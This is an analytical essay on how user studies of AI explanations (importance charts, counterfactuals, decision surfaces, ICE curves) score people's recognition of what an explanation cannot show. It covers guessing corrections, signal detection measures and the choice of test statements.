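Counting only people who got both statements right changes the order. The decision surface comes first with 39 people, followed by the counterfactual with 35, the importance chart with 27 and the displayed model with 19. By this count, a designer who replaced the decision surface with a counterfactual to prevent misreading would not have increased the number of people who both understood the explanation and saw its limits. However, the count favours explanations whose supported statement was easy, so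 it does not prove that the decision surface is the safest choice.

### Did the people who understood more overlook more?

The claim could also mean that people who understand explanations well are more likely to read too much into them. Xuan and colleagues grouped participants by how many of the four supported statements they got right, then compared the groups' average scores on the undeterminable statements. The differences were not significant (p = 0.10), so the result does not support this idea. The test was crude, though, because four statements give only a rough measure of a person's understanding, and the analysis looked for any difference among the groups rather than a steady rise or fall.

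In the reconstructed counts, 20% of people recognised the limit for the importance chart, whether they got the supported statement right (27 of 135) or wrong (13 of 65). For the decision surface, 23% of those who got the supported statement right recognised the limit, compared with 30% of those who got it wrong. For the counterfactual, the rates were 33% and 44%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

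The difference is large only for the displayed model, where limit recognition was 19% among those who got the supported statement right and 35% among those who got it wrong. This difference comes entirely from the logistic regression formula. About 6 of the 51 people who got the supported statement about the formula right also got the undeterminable one right, compared with 27 of the 50 who got the supported one wrong. With the decision tree, the difference was reversed, at 13 of 49 compared with 8 of 50.

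The undeterminable statement about the formula concerned raising blood pressure and BMI, and a reader who understood the weights could defend marking it "false". A reader who didn't understand the formula could have chosen "cannot tell" for both statements and scored a point on this one. So most of the people credited with recognising the formula's limit may not have understood the formula.

This casts doubt on another of the paper's results. Xuan and colleagues found significantly higher limit recognition for explanations of logistic regression than of the decision tree, about 30% compared with 24%. The largest gap was between the formula, at 33%, and the tree, at 21%. There was almost no gap for counterfactuals, which had the same undeterminable statement under both models. The overall difference may therefore come more from the statement about the formula than from any advantage of logistic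 regression.

### What the study supports

The results better support a more modest conclusion, that understanding what an explanation conveys does not protect people from reading too much into it. Most participants could read the decision surface, but three quarters of them still gave a definite answer to a question it does not settle. With the importance chart, getting the supported statement right made no difference to whether people noticed the chart's limit.

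The nine interviews in *Explanation Navigator* had a similar result, as people who read the displayed facts correctly still inferred more than the facts showed. Xuan and colleagues report that four interviewees took the direction of the change in a counterfactual as a sign of whether the input's current value had helped or hurt. Nine interviews are too few to rank the explanations, but they make it less likely that limit recognition was low only because of the pressure of a three-option test.

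Xuan and colleagues note that lay people often infer each input's contribution from decision surfaces and counterfactuals, so they suggest showing a local importance chart alongside either one. The case for this depends on how many people overlook the limits of each explanation, not on whether easier explanations are worse. Participants recognized the limits of the counterfactual more often than those of the other three explanations, yet 61% still failed to answer "cannot tell". Some of them may have marked the statement about BMI and glucose false. That answer would also go beyond the explanation, but it isn't the inference that a second chart is meant to correct.

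## Turning answers into scores

Three possible correct answers and three answers to choose from make nine combinations. Suppose that 50 people see an explanation and each judge two true, two false and four undeterminable statements. These invented counts show how their 400 answers might fall:

| Correct answer | Answered "true" | Answered "false" | Answered "cannot tell" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
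| True | 72 | 10 | 18 | 100 |
| False | 16 | 60 | 24 | 100 |
| Cannot tell | 96 | 44 | 60 | 200 |

Three scores come out of the table:

- Supported accuracy is (72 + 60) / 200 = 0.66.
- Limit recognition is 60 / 200 = 0.30.
- The false "cannot tell" rate, the share of supported statements that people wrongly answered "cannot tell", is (18 + 24) / 200 = 0.21.

In the other 26 answers to supported statements (13%), people marked a true statement false or a false one true. They had misread the explanation or the statement. People who answered "cannot tell" to a supported statement may have overlooked the relevant information, felt unsure or preferred a cautious answer. Supported accuracy counts all of these as errors and doesn't show how many were of each kind.

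The bottom row also contains two kinds of mistake. Ninety-six answers accepted an inference that the explanation doesn't support, and 44 rejected it. Both mistakes go beyond the explanation, but a designer needs to tell them apart to correct the most common misunderstanding. A lopsided split between "true" and "false" suggests that people share a belief, while an even one would suggest guessing.

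### Why one total misleads

Adding up the correct answers gives 192 out of 400, or 48%. Someone who answered "cannot tell" every time without reading the explanation would get 50%, because half of the statements cannot be determined from it.

Half the statements in the 200-person study were undeterminable, so always answering "cannot tell" would have earned 50% there too. By the reconstructed counts, participants averaged 54.5% for the decision surface, 45.5% for the counterfactual, 43.8% for the importance chart and 38.5% for the displayed model. Only the decision surface average is above 50%. The totals for the counterfactual and the importance chart are almost equal, although with the chart people did much better on the supported statements and much worse on the undeterminable one.

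*Explanation Navigator* includes an online experiment with 316 people, some of whom could ask a chatbot about an explanation's limits before the test. Xuan and colleagues asked each person ten questions. The correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell", so always giving that answer would score 60%. Participants without the chatbot averaged 49.3% with a local importance chart and 40.1% with ICE curves.

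The 49.3% total doesn't match its components. Those participants answered 67.6% of the supported questions and 28.7% of the undeterminable ones correctly, and 0.4 × 67.6 + 0.6 × 28.7 comes to 44.3. For people who used the full version of the chatbot with the same chart, Xuan and colleagues report a total of 76.0%, but the components come to 71.6%. Readers can notice these discrepancies only because Xuan and colleagues also report the components.

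The ranking of two explanations by total can reverse even when nobody's understanding has changed. If researchers added undeterminable statements and both explanations kept their rates from the 200-person study, the decision surface would have the higher total until about 69% of the statements were undeterminable, and the counterfactual would have the higher total after that.

### Guessing and penalties

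Someone who guesses at random among the three answers will average one third on supported accuracy, on limit recognition and on the false "cannot tell" rate.

The useful comparison for limit recognition is the same group's false "cannot tell" rate, whatever the number of options. In the 200-person study, limit recognition averaged 0.27 across the four explanations, which is less than random clicking would produce. This doesn't mean the participants were worse than random clickers at noticing what an explanation leaves out. Random clickers notice nothing, since they answer "cannot tell" to a third of the supported statements too.

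The chance of guessing correctly also depends on the question's format. In the 316-person experiment, Xuan and colleagues asked whether an applicant's score would be higher, lower or unchanged after an increase in one factor. With "cannot tell" as the fourth option, a random answer is right a quarter of the time. They also asked which two of six factors had the biggest impact. There are 15 possible pairs, so a randomly chosen pair has a one in 15 chance of being right. This ranking question was one of the supported questions for the importance chart, whereas both kinds of supported question for the ICE curves had four options. Equal accuracy on supported questions would therefore not mean that people understood the two explanations equally well.

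Examiners have long subtracted points for wrong answers to correct for guessing. For true-false questions, the score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, a rule that goes back to 1920 according to the review *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*. The rule assumes that people who guess are right as often as they are wrong, so each wrong answer is subtracted to cancel one lucky right answer. For questions with n options, *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* gives the penalty as 1/(n − 1). With three options, a wrong answer loses half a point, and the expected score from random guessing is 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.

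This penalty removes the benefit of random guessing but not of always answering "cannot tell". If a share u of the statements is undeterminable, that strategy scores an average of u − (1 − u)/2 points per statement, which is 0.25 when half are undeterminable and 0.40 when 60% are. It averages zero only when u is one third. With equal numbers of true, false and undeterminable statements, any strategy that ignores the statements averages zero. Researchers who must report one number should at least balance the statements this way, though that number still wouldn't show which kind of statement people got wrong.

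Medical schools use a related method in progress tests, which students take repeatedly during their training. *The don't know option in progress testing* describes a true-false version in which a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and "don't know" scores zero. Zero is sensible for "don't know", which admits ignorance, but a correct "cannot tell" is a right answer and should earn a point.

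Penalties can also change how people answer. Under the medical schools' rule, a student gains on average by answering whenever they are more than 50% sure. But *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* points out that cautious students tend to avoid the risk of answering even when they know something about the question, so the scores partly reflect attitudes to risk. If researchers announced a penalty, participants who mistake "cannot tell" for a safe option might choose it for the same reason.

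The theory behind the correction does not fit undeterminable statements well. The scoring review reports the standard criticism that the theory assumes people either know the answer or guess blindly. A participant who ranks factors by the steepness of their ICE curves does neither, because they are using a method that gives them the same wrong answer every time.

### How an answer tendency can imitate understanding

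Some people may choose "cannot tell" more readily than others, or more readily with one explanation than with another, regardless of the statement. The following model does not come from the studies. It is an analysis of their published scores that shows how much this tendency could explain.

Suppose that people choose "cannot tell" with probability c for every statement, supported or not. When they don't choose it, they judge supported statements correctly with probability a. Then:

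supported accuracy = (1 − c) × a

limit recognition = c

false "cannot tell" rate = c

These people have no ability to distinguish supported statements from undeterminable ones. With a fixed at 0.85 and c set to each explanation's limit recognition in the 200-person study, the model gives these results:

| Explanation | c | Supported accuracy in the model | Supported accuracy in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
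| Importance chart | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Counterfactual | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Displayed model | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Decision surface | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

The model almost exactly reproduces the results for the importance chart and the counterfactual. In this model, people read both equally well but were about twice as ready to answer "cannot tell" when they saw a counterfactual, which raised their limit recognition and lowered their supported accuracy. The counterfactual would then look harder to understand and less misleading, as Xuan and colleagues describe it, even if nobody had noticed its limits.

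The match for the importance chart depends on its reconstructed limit recognition of 0.20, or 40 people. The published McNemar statistic of 74.59 supports that figure. With a count of 40, the statistic implies that 121 people got only one of the two statements right. With 39 or 41, it would imply 123.6 or 118.5 people, which aren't whole numbers.

The model also predicts that about 27 people (0.68 × 0.20 × 200) should get both statements about the importance chart right, and the reconstructed count is 27. This match is weaker support than it looks, because any process in which success on one statement was independent of success on the other would give the same number.

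For the displayed model, lowering a to about 0.68 would make the prediction match the data. This adjustment is reasonable because a formula or tree is harder to read than a chart.

No adjustment works for the decision surface. There, 24% of participants answered "cannot tell" to the undeterminable statement (c = 0.24). If the same share had answered "cannot tell" to the supported statement, accuracy on it could not have exceeded 0.76, even if nobody misread the map. Accuracy was 0.85, so at most 15% can have given that answer.

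This gap is probably not due to chance. In the least favourable case, all 30 people who got the supported statement wrong answered "cannot tell". The reconstructed counts would then include 39 people who chose "cannot tell" only for the undeterminable statement and 21 who chose it only for the supported one. McNemar's test gives (39 − 21)²/60 = 5.4, above the 3.84 needed for significance. So the statement affected how people used "cannot tell" with the decision surface, although some may have reacted to the vague phrase "most influential" rather than to a gap in the explanation.

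The model's success with the counterfactual does not prove that people behaved like this. Here are two imaginary groups of 100 people with the same published scores:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported statement: correct | 52 | 52 |
| Supported statement: true and false confused | 9 | 43 |
| Supported statement: "cannot tell" | 39 | 5 |
| Undeterminable statement: "cannot tell" | 39 | 39 |

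People in group A answer "cannot tell" equally often for both statements. People in group B often misread the counterfactual, but they seldom answer "cannot tell" unless the explanation doesn't settle the matter. A designer should help group A recognise the explanation's limits and help group B read the explanation. Both groups have the same supported accuracy and limit recognition, so only the false "cannot tell" rate can distinguish them.

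### Correcting for the tendency

The simplest correction subtracts the false "cannot tell" rate from limit recognition. In the invented example at the start, that gives 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09. Group A scores 0 and group B scores 0.34. Anyone who ignores the statements averages zero, whether they always answer "cannot tell", never do or choose it at random.

Vocabulary tests provide a precedent. If people simply tick the words they know, some will exaggerate. *Disease vocabulary size as a surrogate marker for physicians' disease knowledge volume* describes a remedy that Meara and Buxton proposed: adding invented words and penalising people who claim to know them. Applied to "cannot tell" answers, with L for limit recognition and F for the false "cannot tell" rate, the formula is:

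corrected limit recognition = (L − F) / (1 − F)

This calculation assumes that some people recognise the limit and that the others answer "cannot tell" as often as they do for supported statements. If so, only about 11% of people in the invented example recognised the limit (0.09/0.79 = 0.11), and most of the correct "cannot tell" answers came from the others' general tendency to give that answer.

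Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, starts from a different assumption. Each statement leaves a person with a stronger or weaker impression that it goes beyond the explanation, and the person answers "cannot tell" when the impression passes some threshold. A low threshold produces many "cannot tell" answers of both kinds. If the impressions from supported and undeterminable statements follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, measures how well the person distinguishes the two kinds of statement. This measure is d′, pronounced "d prime":

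d′ = Φ⁻¹(L) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. In the invented example, d′ is −0.52 − (−0.81), or about 0.28. A d′ of 0 means no ability to distinguish the statements.

Plain subtraction can mislead because its result also depends on how readily a person chooses "cannot tell". Two people may distinguish the statements equally well, each with a d′ of 1. One has a moderate threshold for choosing "cannot tell", with a limit recognition of 0.69 and a false "cannot tell" rate of 0.31, so subtraction gives 0.38. The other is reluctant to choose it and has rates of 0.16 and 0.02, so subtraction gives 0.14.

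*Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) proposes using signal detection to assess explanations of automated recommendations, with separate measures of sensitivity and bias. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses d′, the sensitivity measure, in a task where people judged whether a teammate was an AI, a human or "not sure". Its formula counts only the "AI" and "human" answers. A test of explanations has to count "cannot tell" as well, because that is the answer under study. Researchers should combine "true" and "false" into a single answer, meaning that the explanation settles the matter, and compare it with "cannot tell". They should still report supported accuracy separately, because d′ then no longer shows whether people chose correctly between "true" and "false".

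d′ is a crude measure when each person judges only a few statements. A rate of 0 or 1 would make it infinite, so a common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to the number of trials. *Phonological discrimination and contrast detection in pupillometry* does this for a hearing task. With only one statement of each kind per explanation, as in the 200-person study, the corrected rates could only be 0.25 or 0.75, and a person's d′ could only be −1.35, 0 or 1.35.

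Pooling everyone's answers avoids this problem but tends to understate d′ when people have different thresholds. If one person has a limit recognition of 0.84 and a false "cannot tell" rate of 0.50, and another has rates of 0.16 and 0.02, each has a d′ of about 1. Their averaged rates, 0.50 and 0.26, give a d′ of only 0.64.

Research on misinformation shows how much the correction can matter. *Bad News* is a browser game in which players spread fake news to learn its techniques. Early evaluations found that people rated false headlines as less reliable after playing. But Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) explain in *Re-examining the bad news game* that players might simply have become more suspicious of all headlines. They cite a reanalysis that separated the two effects and found that, in all but two cases, the game had made people more sceptical without making them better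 at telling true headlines from false ones. A lesson about the limits of explanations could likewise raise limit recognition by encouraging people to answer "cannot tell" to everything.

Some of the evidence on misinformation is positive. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites a recent meta-analysis in which interventions of this kind improved people's ability to distinguish true from false. It also suggests that the added scepticism may partly come from studies that show more false items than true ones. Similarly, if the correct answer to most statements in a test is "cannot tell", participants could notice and start choosing it more often.

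Seabrooke and colleagues used people's reliability ratings on a seven-point scale to avoid relying on a single threshold. They treated each point as a possible cut-off between "true" and "false", plotted the resulting rates as a curve and measured the area under it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 200-person study could support a similar analysis because participants rated their confidence in every answer. A confident "cannot tell" would go at one end of the scale, a confident "true" or "false" at the other, and unsure answers in between.

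### What the published checks establish

Xuan and colleagues looked for signs that participants were answering carelessly. On average, people chose "cannot infer from the explanation" for 1.875 of the eight statements. People with low confidence chose it only slightly more often, for 1.95 statements. Accuracy was also similar for the true and false versions of the supported statements.

These checks are useful. Few people can have chosen "cannot infer" for everything, and low confidence doesn't seem to have been the main reason for choosing it. If people had tended to agree with whatever they read, they would have done better on the true versions than on the false ones. But people would still pass all three checks if they had a fixed tendency to choose "cannot infer" about twice in eight, regardless of their confidence. This would lower accuracy on true and false versions by the same amount.

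The average becomes more informative when combined with the reconstructed counts. For 200 people, 1.875 answers each comes to 375 "cannot tell" answers. Of these, 219 were correct answers to undeterminable statements, which leaves 156 for supported ones:

| | Correct | True and false confused | "Cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 answers to supported statements | 510 | 134 | 156 (wrong) |
| 800 answers to undeterminable statements | 219 | n/a | 219 (correct) |

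The average false "cannot tell" rate was therefore about 0.20, compared with an average limit recognition of 0.27. If answer tendency alone explained the results, the 219 correct "cannot tell" answers would have come with about 219 wrong ones, and participants would have averaged roughly 2.2 "cannot tell" answers in eight, not 1.875. Participants as a group therefore distinguished the two kinds of statement, but only slightly, with a difference of 0.08 between the rates and a pooled d′ of about 0.26.

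Those figures combine all four explanations, and the decision surface alone accounts for a good part of the difference. They are consistent with a wide range of results for the other three. A fixed answer tendency could explain the results for both the importance chart and the counterfactual only if 40 people wrongly answered "cannot tell" to the chart's supported statement and 77 to the counterfactual's. Those 117 answers would leave 39 of the 156 wrong "cannot tell" answers for the decision surface and the displayed model together.

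This is possible but a little implausible. Half the participants got the supported statement about the displayed model wrong, and it would be odd if few of them had answered "cannot tell" about a formula or tree they couldn't follow. It seems more likely that a tendency to answer "cannot tell" produced much of the counterfactual's apparent advantage and that some people also noticed the counterfactual's limits. For example, if 57 people had wrongly answered "cannot tell" to the counterfactual's supported statement, the corrected difference would be 0.10, about the same as the smallest possible value for the decision surface.

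### Chance differences between people and statements

Answers from the same person tend to resemble each other, and so do answers to the same statement. Mixed models are regressions that account for both kinds of similarity. They include a separate adjustment for each participant and each statement, and treat these adjustments as random draws from a wider population of people and statements. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains the purpose with the example of logic puzzles, where researchers want to draw conclusions about puzzles of a certain kind, not only the ones they used.

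For the 316-person experiment, Xuan and colleagues used a mixed model with adjustments for participants and questions. It predicts whether an answer is correct. A small change would separate answer tendency from the ability to distinguish statements, by predicting whether the answer is "cannot tell":

Φ⁻¹(probability of "cannot tell") = t + d × U + person + statement

U is 1 for an undeterminable statement and 0 for a supported one. The number t is the general tendency to answer "cannot tell", and d is the d′ of a typical person judging typical statements. Researchers can estimate t and d separately for each explanation and test whether d differs between explanations. They can also let d vary from person to person, since some people may be better at noticing an explanation's limits.

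Xuan and colleagues mention no such participant adjustments in the regressions for the 200-person study, although each participant gave four answers about undeterminable statements. Because everyone saw all four explanations, leaving out the adjustments probably made comparisons between explanations slightly too cautious. But each person saw only one kind of model, so the comparison between logistic regression and the decision tree would not have been cautious enough, because four similar answers from one person counted as four independent pieces of evidence.

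Adjusting for statements could not fix this problem in that study. Each explanation of each kind of model had only one undeterminable statement, so no analysis of the data can separate the effect of the explanation from that of the statement's wording. Suppose that limit recognition for the same explanation typically varies by 10 percentage points from one statement to another. Two explanations with one statement each would then typically differ by about 14 points because of the choice of statements alone, which is more than the 12-point gap between the counterfactual and the displayed model. With ten statements each, the typical difference would fall to between 4 and 5 points.

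One study of the *Bad News* game, with 1,002 participants in India, was a rare case in which playing seemed to improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. But everyone rated one set of headlines before playing and another set afterwards, and the later set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the sets for about half of them. This time, participants' average ability to tell true from false did not improve (p = 0.63). Researchers who test people before and after a lesson on explanations should also swap the order of their statement sets for half the participants.

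Researchers should publish a table for each explanation, with one row per statement and the number of people who answered "true", "false" and "cannot tell". Readers could then calculate every score in this section except those that need individual answers. For those, anonymised data would be enough. In the 200-person study, 95 people got the supported statement about the counterfactual wrong. If 77 of them answered "cannot tell", the limit recognition score of 0.39 is no evidence that anyone noticed what the counterfactual leaves out. If only 10 of them gave that answer, about a third of the participants probably noticed what it leaves out.

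## How the choice of undeterminable statements changes the result

Every explanation leaves countless statements undeterminable. The counterfactual about €10,000 more income doesn't establish whether income was the main reason for the refusal, or whether the bank trained its model in Norway. "Cannot tell" is correct for both statements, but hardly anyone would infer something about Norway from a sentence about income. Limit recognition would therefore be close to 100% in a test full of statements like the one about Norway, and far lower in a test full of statements about the main reason, even with the same explanation and participants.

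### The unsupported steps that people take

It helps to sort undeterminable statements by the step a reader would have to take to believe them:

| Unsupported step | Explanation | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| From one case to all cases | One applicant's ICE curve, which rises with income | A higher income would raise every applicant's score |
| From importance to direction | A global chart with a long bar for debt | More debt lowers the score |
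| From appearing in a counterfactual to being important | €10,000 more income would have secured the loan | Income was the main reason for the refusal |
| From the model's behaviour to a cause in the real world | €10,000 more income would have secured the loan | A higher income makes people more careful with money |
| None (a remote claim) | Any | The bank trained the model in Norway |

Readers can also mistake a global importance chart for an explanation of one person's result. Xuan and colleagues write that participants in the 200-person study inferred from the importance chart whether an input had counted for or against a particular prediction. But the undeterminable statement for that chart, about raising BMI and age, mentioned no particular person. It tested whether participants inferred the direction of an input's effect from its importance, so the results for the chart provide no evidence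 about whether they mistook it for an explanation of one person's result.

Unlike most undeterminable statements, those about real-world causes are about the world rather than the model. A bank's model may give higher scores to people with landline phones because such people tended to repay their loans in the past, even though installing a landline wouldn't make anyone more likely to repay. A reader with the model's complete formula still couldn't tell whether landlines make people repay. The compatible-models rule covers these statements only if it includes possible worlds as well as possible models.

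People do draw conclusions about the world from explanations of a model. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise Tom, a friend who wanted a higher salary. A control group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system, using factors such as education, had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual for each of nine factors, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated how strongly they would recommend each change to Tom. People who had read the counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than either of the other groups, but they didn't rate the factors as better predictors of salary than the group that had seen only the prediction.

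The effect of counterfactuals depended on the factor. They had no significant effect on recommendations about taking an advanced degree or changing sector, which people already favoured without seeing counterfactuals. The effect came from the other seven factors, which included office plants, smart watches and expensive haircuts. A researcher who had asked only about degrees might have concluded that counterfactuals do not affect causal beliefs.

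The published effect size for this experiment, 0.03, is consistent with a test that treated all 837 ratings as if they came from different people, so the p-values overstate the evidence. A second experiment with 271 people produced the same pattern, which makes the effect more credible. In that experiment, a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations weakened the effect.

### What nine people read into three explanations

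Researchers who want to use statements that people might really believe need to know which reasoning steps people take, and the nine interviews in *Explanation Navigator* are a good source. Xuan and colleagues recruited people who had applied for a credit card before, gave them two minutes with each explanation of Alex's score, and asked them to explain how they reached every answer. The table shows how many people relied on an unsupported assumption. "Supported" means Xuan and colleagues judged that the explanation could answer the question.

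| Question | Local importance chart | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered most? | Supported | 7 | 9 |
| Did the current value help or hurt? | Supported | 4 | 6 |
| What would happen if the input went up? | 4 | 1 | Supported |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 | Supported | Supported |

All nine also assumed that the trends in Alex's ICE curves would hold for other applicants.

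The participants had reasons for their answers. One decided that Alex's record of on-time payments had affected the score most because it "has the steepest curve". Another argued that if the counterfactual required an input to increase, that input "must have contributed negatively to the result before". A third concluded from the negative bars on the importance chart that "their values were low and we need to increase them".

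Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the counterfactual or the local importance chart is more misleading, and can include only one undeterminable statement about each. The chart's statement is about what would happen if an input went up, which four of the nine people tried to work out from the bars. If the counterfactual's statement is about which inputs mattered most, seven people are likely to get it wrong, and the counterfactual looks more misleading. The chart looks more misleading if the counterfactual's statement is instead about an input going up, because only one person is likely to get that wrong.

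Nine interviews are too few to establish either ranking. In both comparisons, four people made the mistake only with the explanation that looks worse, and one person made it only with the other. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven three times in eight. The interviews are stronger evidence that the two statements about the counterfactual differ. Six people used the counterfactual to rank the inputs but not to predict the effect of an increase, and nobody did the reverse. Chance would produce such a one-sided split only once in 32 times, but this pair was picked as the most striking in the table, so the difference would probably be smaller in a repeat study.

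It is also unclear what the other participants answered. Seven of the combinations in the table were unanswerable, so nine people gave 63 answers to them, and Xuan and colleagues list an unsupported assumption for 34 of those answers. They write that participants "rarely concluded" that information was unavailable, so some of the other 29 answers were probably guesses or inferences that the table leaves out. In a written test, participants might therefore do worse with the counterfactual on the statement about an input going up than a count of one suggests.

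One of the "supported" entries is doubtful too. All nine participants advised Alex by adding up the effects of several changes from the ICE curves, although each curve varies only one input. If a model raised the score only when two inputs increased together, both curves would be flat and their effects would add up to zero. A neural network like the one in the interviews could behave this way, so "these two changes together would bring Alex to 50" is another undeterminable statement that people are likely to believe.

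Xuan and colleagues stopped recruiting after nine people because later interviews revealed no substantively new patterns. The lack of new patterns is a good reason to think they found the common mistakes, but it doesn't show how common each mistake is. The interviews are most useful as a source of statements for a larger test.

They also suggest that researchers consider whether an undeterminable statement is true of the model. Later in the interviews, participants saw all three explanations together. One participant, who had ranked the inputs by their ICE curves, took the importance chart as proof that this method worked because the two seemed to agree. A test should include some undeterminable statements that are false of the model, since believing those does the most harm.

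### The statements in the 200-person study

The cleanest comparison in the study is between the counterfactual and the decision surface, which differed by 15 points in limit recognition and shared the statement that BMI and glucose were the "MOST influential factors" in the person's result. Because of this, every participant judged almost the same sentence twice. By the reconstructed counts, about 75% of people were either right both times or wrong both times, compared with the 56% expected if the two answers were unrelated. Some people are probably better than others at noticing limits, but some may have repeated their earlier answer. Repetition would narrow the gap between the two rates, so the real gap may be larger than 15 points.

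The comparison covers only whether readers infer that an input is important because it appears in an explanation. It doesn't show which explanation is more misleading about other things, such as other patients. A reader who forgot that a decision surface holds the other inputs at one person's values might apply the whole map to everybody. A counterfactual about one person's glucose and BMI might lead to that mistake less often.

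The importance chart's own statement, about raising BMI and age, tests a different step and agrees with common medical knowledge. Limit recognition was 20% for the chart and 39% for the counterfactual, but the gap could come from the chart, the step or medical knowledge.

Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the statements vary between explanations and may differ in difficulty. They argue that the wording had a negligible effect on the results, partly because people did about equally well on the true and false versions of the supported statements. That comparison doesn't cover the undeterminable statements, which had only one version each. More helpfully, they suggest that future studies use a skeleton statement into which researchers can insert different pieces of information.

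### Why more participants do not help

Psychologists met this problem when they studied whether jurors find child witnesses less credible than adults. In the usual experiment, a child or an adult read the same testimony on video, and participants rated the witness. Some experiments found children less credible, some found them more credible and some found no difference. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, attribute the conflicting results to the use of only one or two witnesses of each age. When Wells and two colleagues filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult, so the earlier results could depend on which child and which adult the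 researchers had filmed.

Wells and Windschitl describe such experiments as having a functional sample size of one, however many people take part. They also found that students and psychology faculty tended to miss the problem unless it was fairly obvious. One remedy they suggest is to name the example instead of the category. For example, "People overlook the limits of importance charts more than those of counterfactuals" would become "People accepted a claim about BMI and age beside an importance chart more than a claim about BMI and glucose beside a counterfactual," and few readers would generalize from the second version.

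Suppose that limit recognition varies between statements about the same explanation with a standard deviation of 0.15. If two explanations have one independently chosen statement each, the difference between them has a standard error from the choice of statements alone of

√(0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.21

The difference between the counterfactual and the importance chart was 0.19, so it is smaller than one standard error. Adding participants reduces only the error that comes from participants. With limit recognition of 0.39 and 0.20, and assuming that each person judges one statement about each explanation, the total standard error is:

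| Participants | Statements per explanation | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.217 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 0.212 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.081 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.065 |

Nobody can calculate the real standard deviation from the 200-person study, because the calculation needs at least two statements about the same explanation. Research on process models, the diagrams that companies use to show the order of tasks, suggests that 0.15 is realistic. Melcher and Seese (2008), in *Towards Validating Prediction Systems for Process Understandability*, used a diagram with only five tasks so that they could ask every possible question of four kinds. Eighteen students took part, and nine answered each question.

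| Kind of question | Number of questions | Average share correct | Standard deviation between questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of two tasks | 20 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Whether a task repeats | 5 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Whether two tasks overlap in time | 10 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Whether two tasks exclude each other | 10 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

For the questions about order, the share of correct answers ranged from 0% to 100%. A researcher who asked only one of them could have concluded that everyone understood the diagram or that no one did, depending on the question. Only nine people answered each question, but chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 13 percentage points in the share of correct answers.

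Nobody correctly answered any of the four questions about whether task A came before another task. Task A came before the other task in only some runs of the process, but eight of the nine students answered "always" all four times. This suggests that they misread the diagram or the question in the same way. Undeterminable statements could produce similar clusters of errors, since everyone who ranks inputs by the slope of their ICE curves will get every statement about ranking wrong. Ten statements about ranking would measure that one mistake precisely but wouldn't measure any others. Melcher and Seese therefore recommend covering every kind of question as well as choosing questions at random.

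### False statements and giveaway wording

The choice of false statements can distort supported accuracy in the same way. A false statement is useful only if someone who misreads the explanation would believe it. For the decision tree's surface, the false statement was that raising glucose to 135 would change the result if BMI stayed the same. A reader who followed the glucose axis and forgot about BMI might accept that, so rejecting it is a sign that the reader read the map properly.

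The false statement about the tree's importance chart was that insulin influences the prediction for this user "and all other users". People who have taken many tests learn to distrust "all", and could reject the statement without looking at the chart. If a false statement is too easy to reject, the explanation will seem clearer than it is. Test designers can check a distractor by seeing whether people who do badly on the rest of the test choose it more often than people who do well. With four supported statements per person, as in the 200-person study, this check can only be rough.

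The capital letters in "MOST influential" may have made some readers suspicious of so strong a claim. Others might have been more inclined to accept it because the note beside the counterfactual also used capitals, in "SMALLEST possible change". The note beside the decision surface called the inputs on its axes "the two selected factors", which could suggest that someone had selected them for their importance. So even the shared statement appeared beside different cues. Researchers can measure the effect of such details by randomly giving half the participants a plainer version.

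The decision tree statements contained a more systematic cue. For three of the four explanations, both supported statements gave specific values, such as a BMI of 36, while the undeterminable statement gave none. A participant who noticed this could have identified those undeterminable statements without understanding the explanations. The low scores suggest that few people noticed, but a longer test would give them more opportunity to do so.

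The undeterminable statements about the decision tree were also all ones that a careless reader would tend to accept, so anyone in the habit of agreeing would get them wrong. Adding reversed versions, such as "Raising BMI will lower the predicted risk", would show whether people are inferring something from the chart or agreeing with whatever they read.

### Showing the statements without the explanation

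When someone marks a statement "true" beside an importance chart, the chart may not be the reason. They may have believed it already. Researchers can find out by giving the same statements to a control group that doesn't see the explanation. These invented figures show how much that could matter:

| Statement | "True" without the explanation | "True" with the explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
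| Raising BMI and age raises the predicted risk (importance chart) | 65% | 68% | 3 points |
| BMI and glucose are the most influential factors (decision surface) | 30% | 60% | 30 points |

More people accept the statement beside the importance chart, but the chart has changed few people's beliefs. The decision surface has led 30% of people to a belief they would not otherwise have held. A designer might respond to the chart result by warning people that the model can contradict medical knowledge, and to the surface result by changing the surface or its caption.

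The 200-person study compared the other explanations with the displayed model, which was a formula or tree, and had no group without an explanation. Baer and colleagues point out the same limitation in their line-graph experiment. Everyone saw some highlighting, so they can't tell whether the less accurate highlighting was useless or drew attention away from the right part of the graph.

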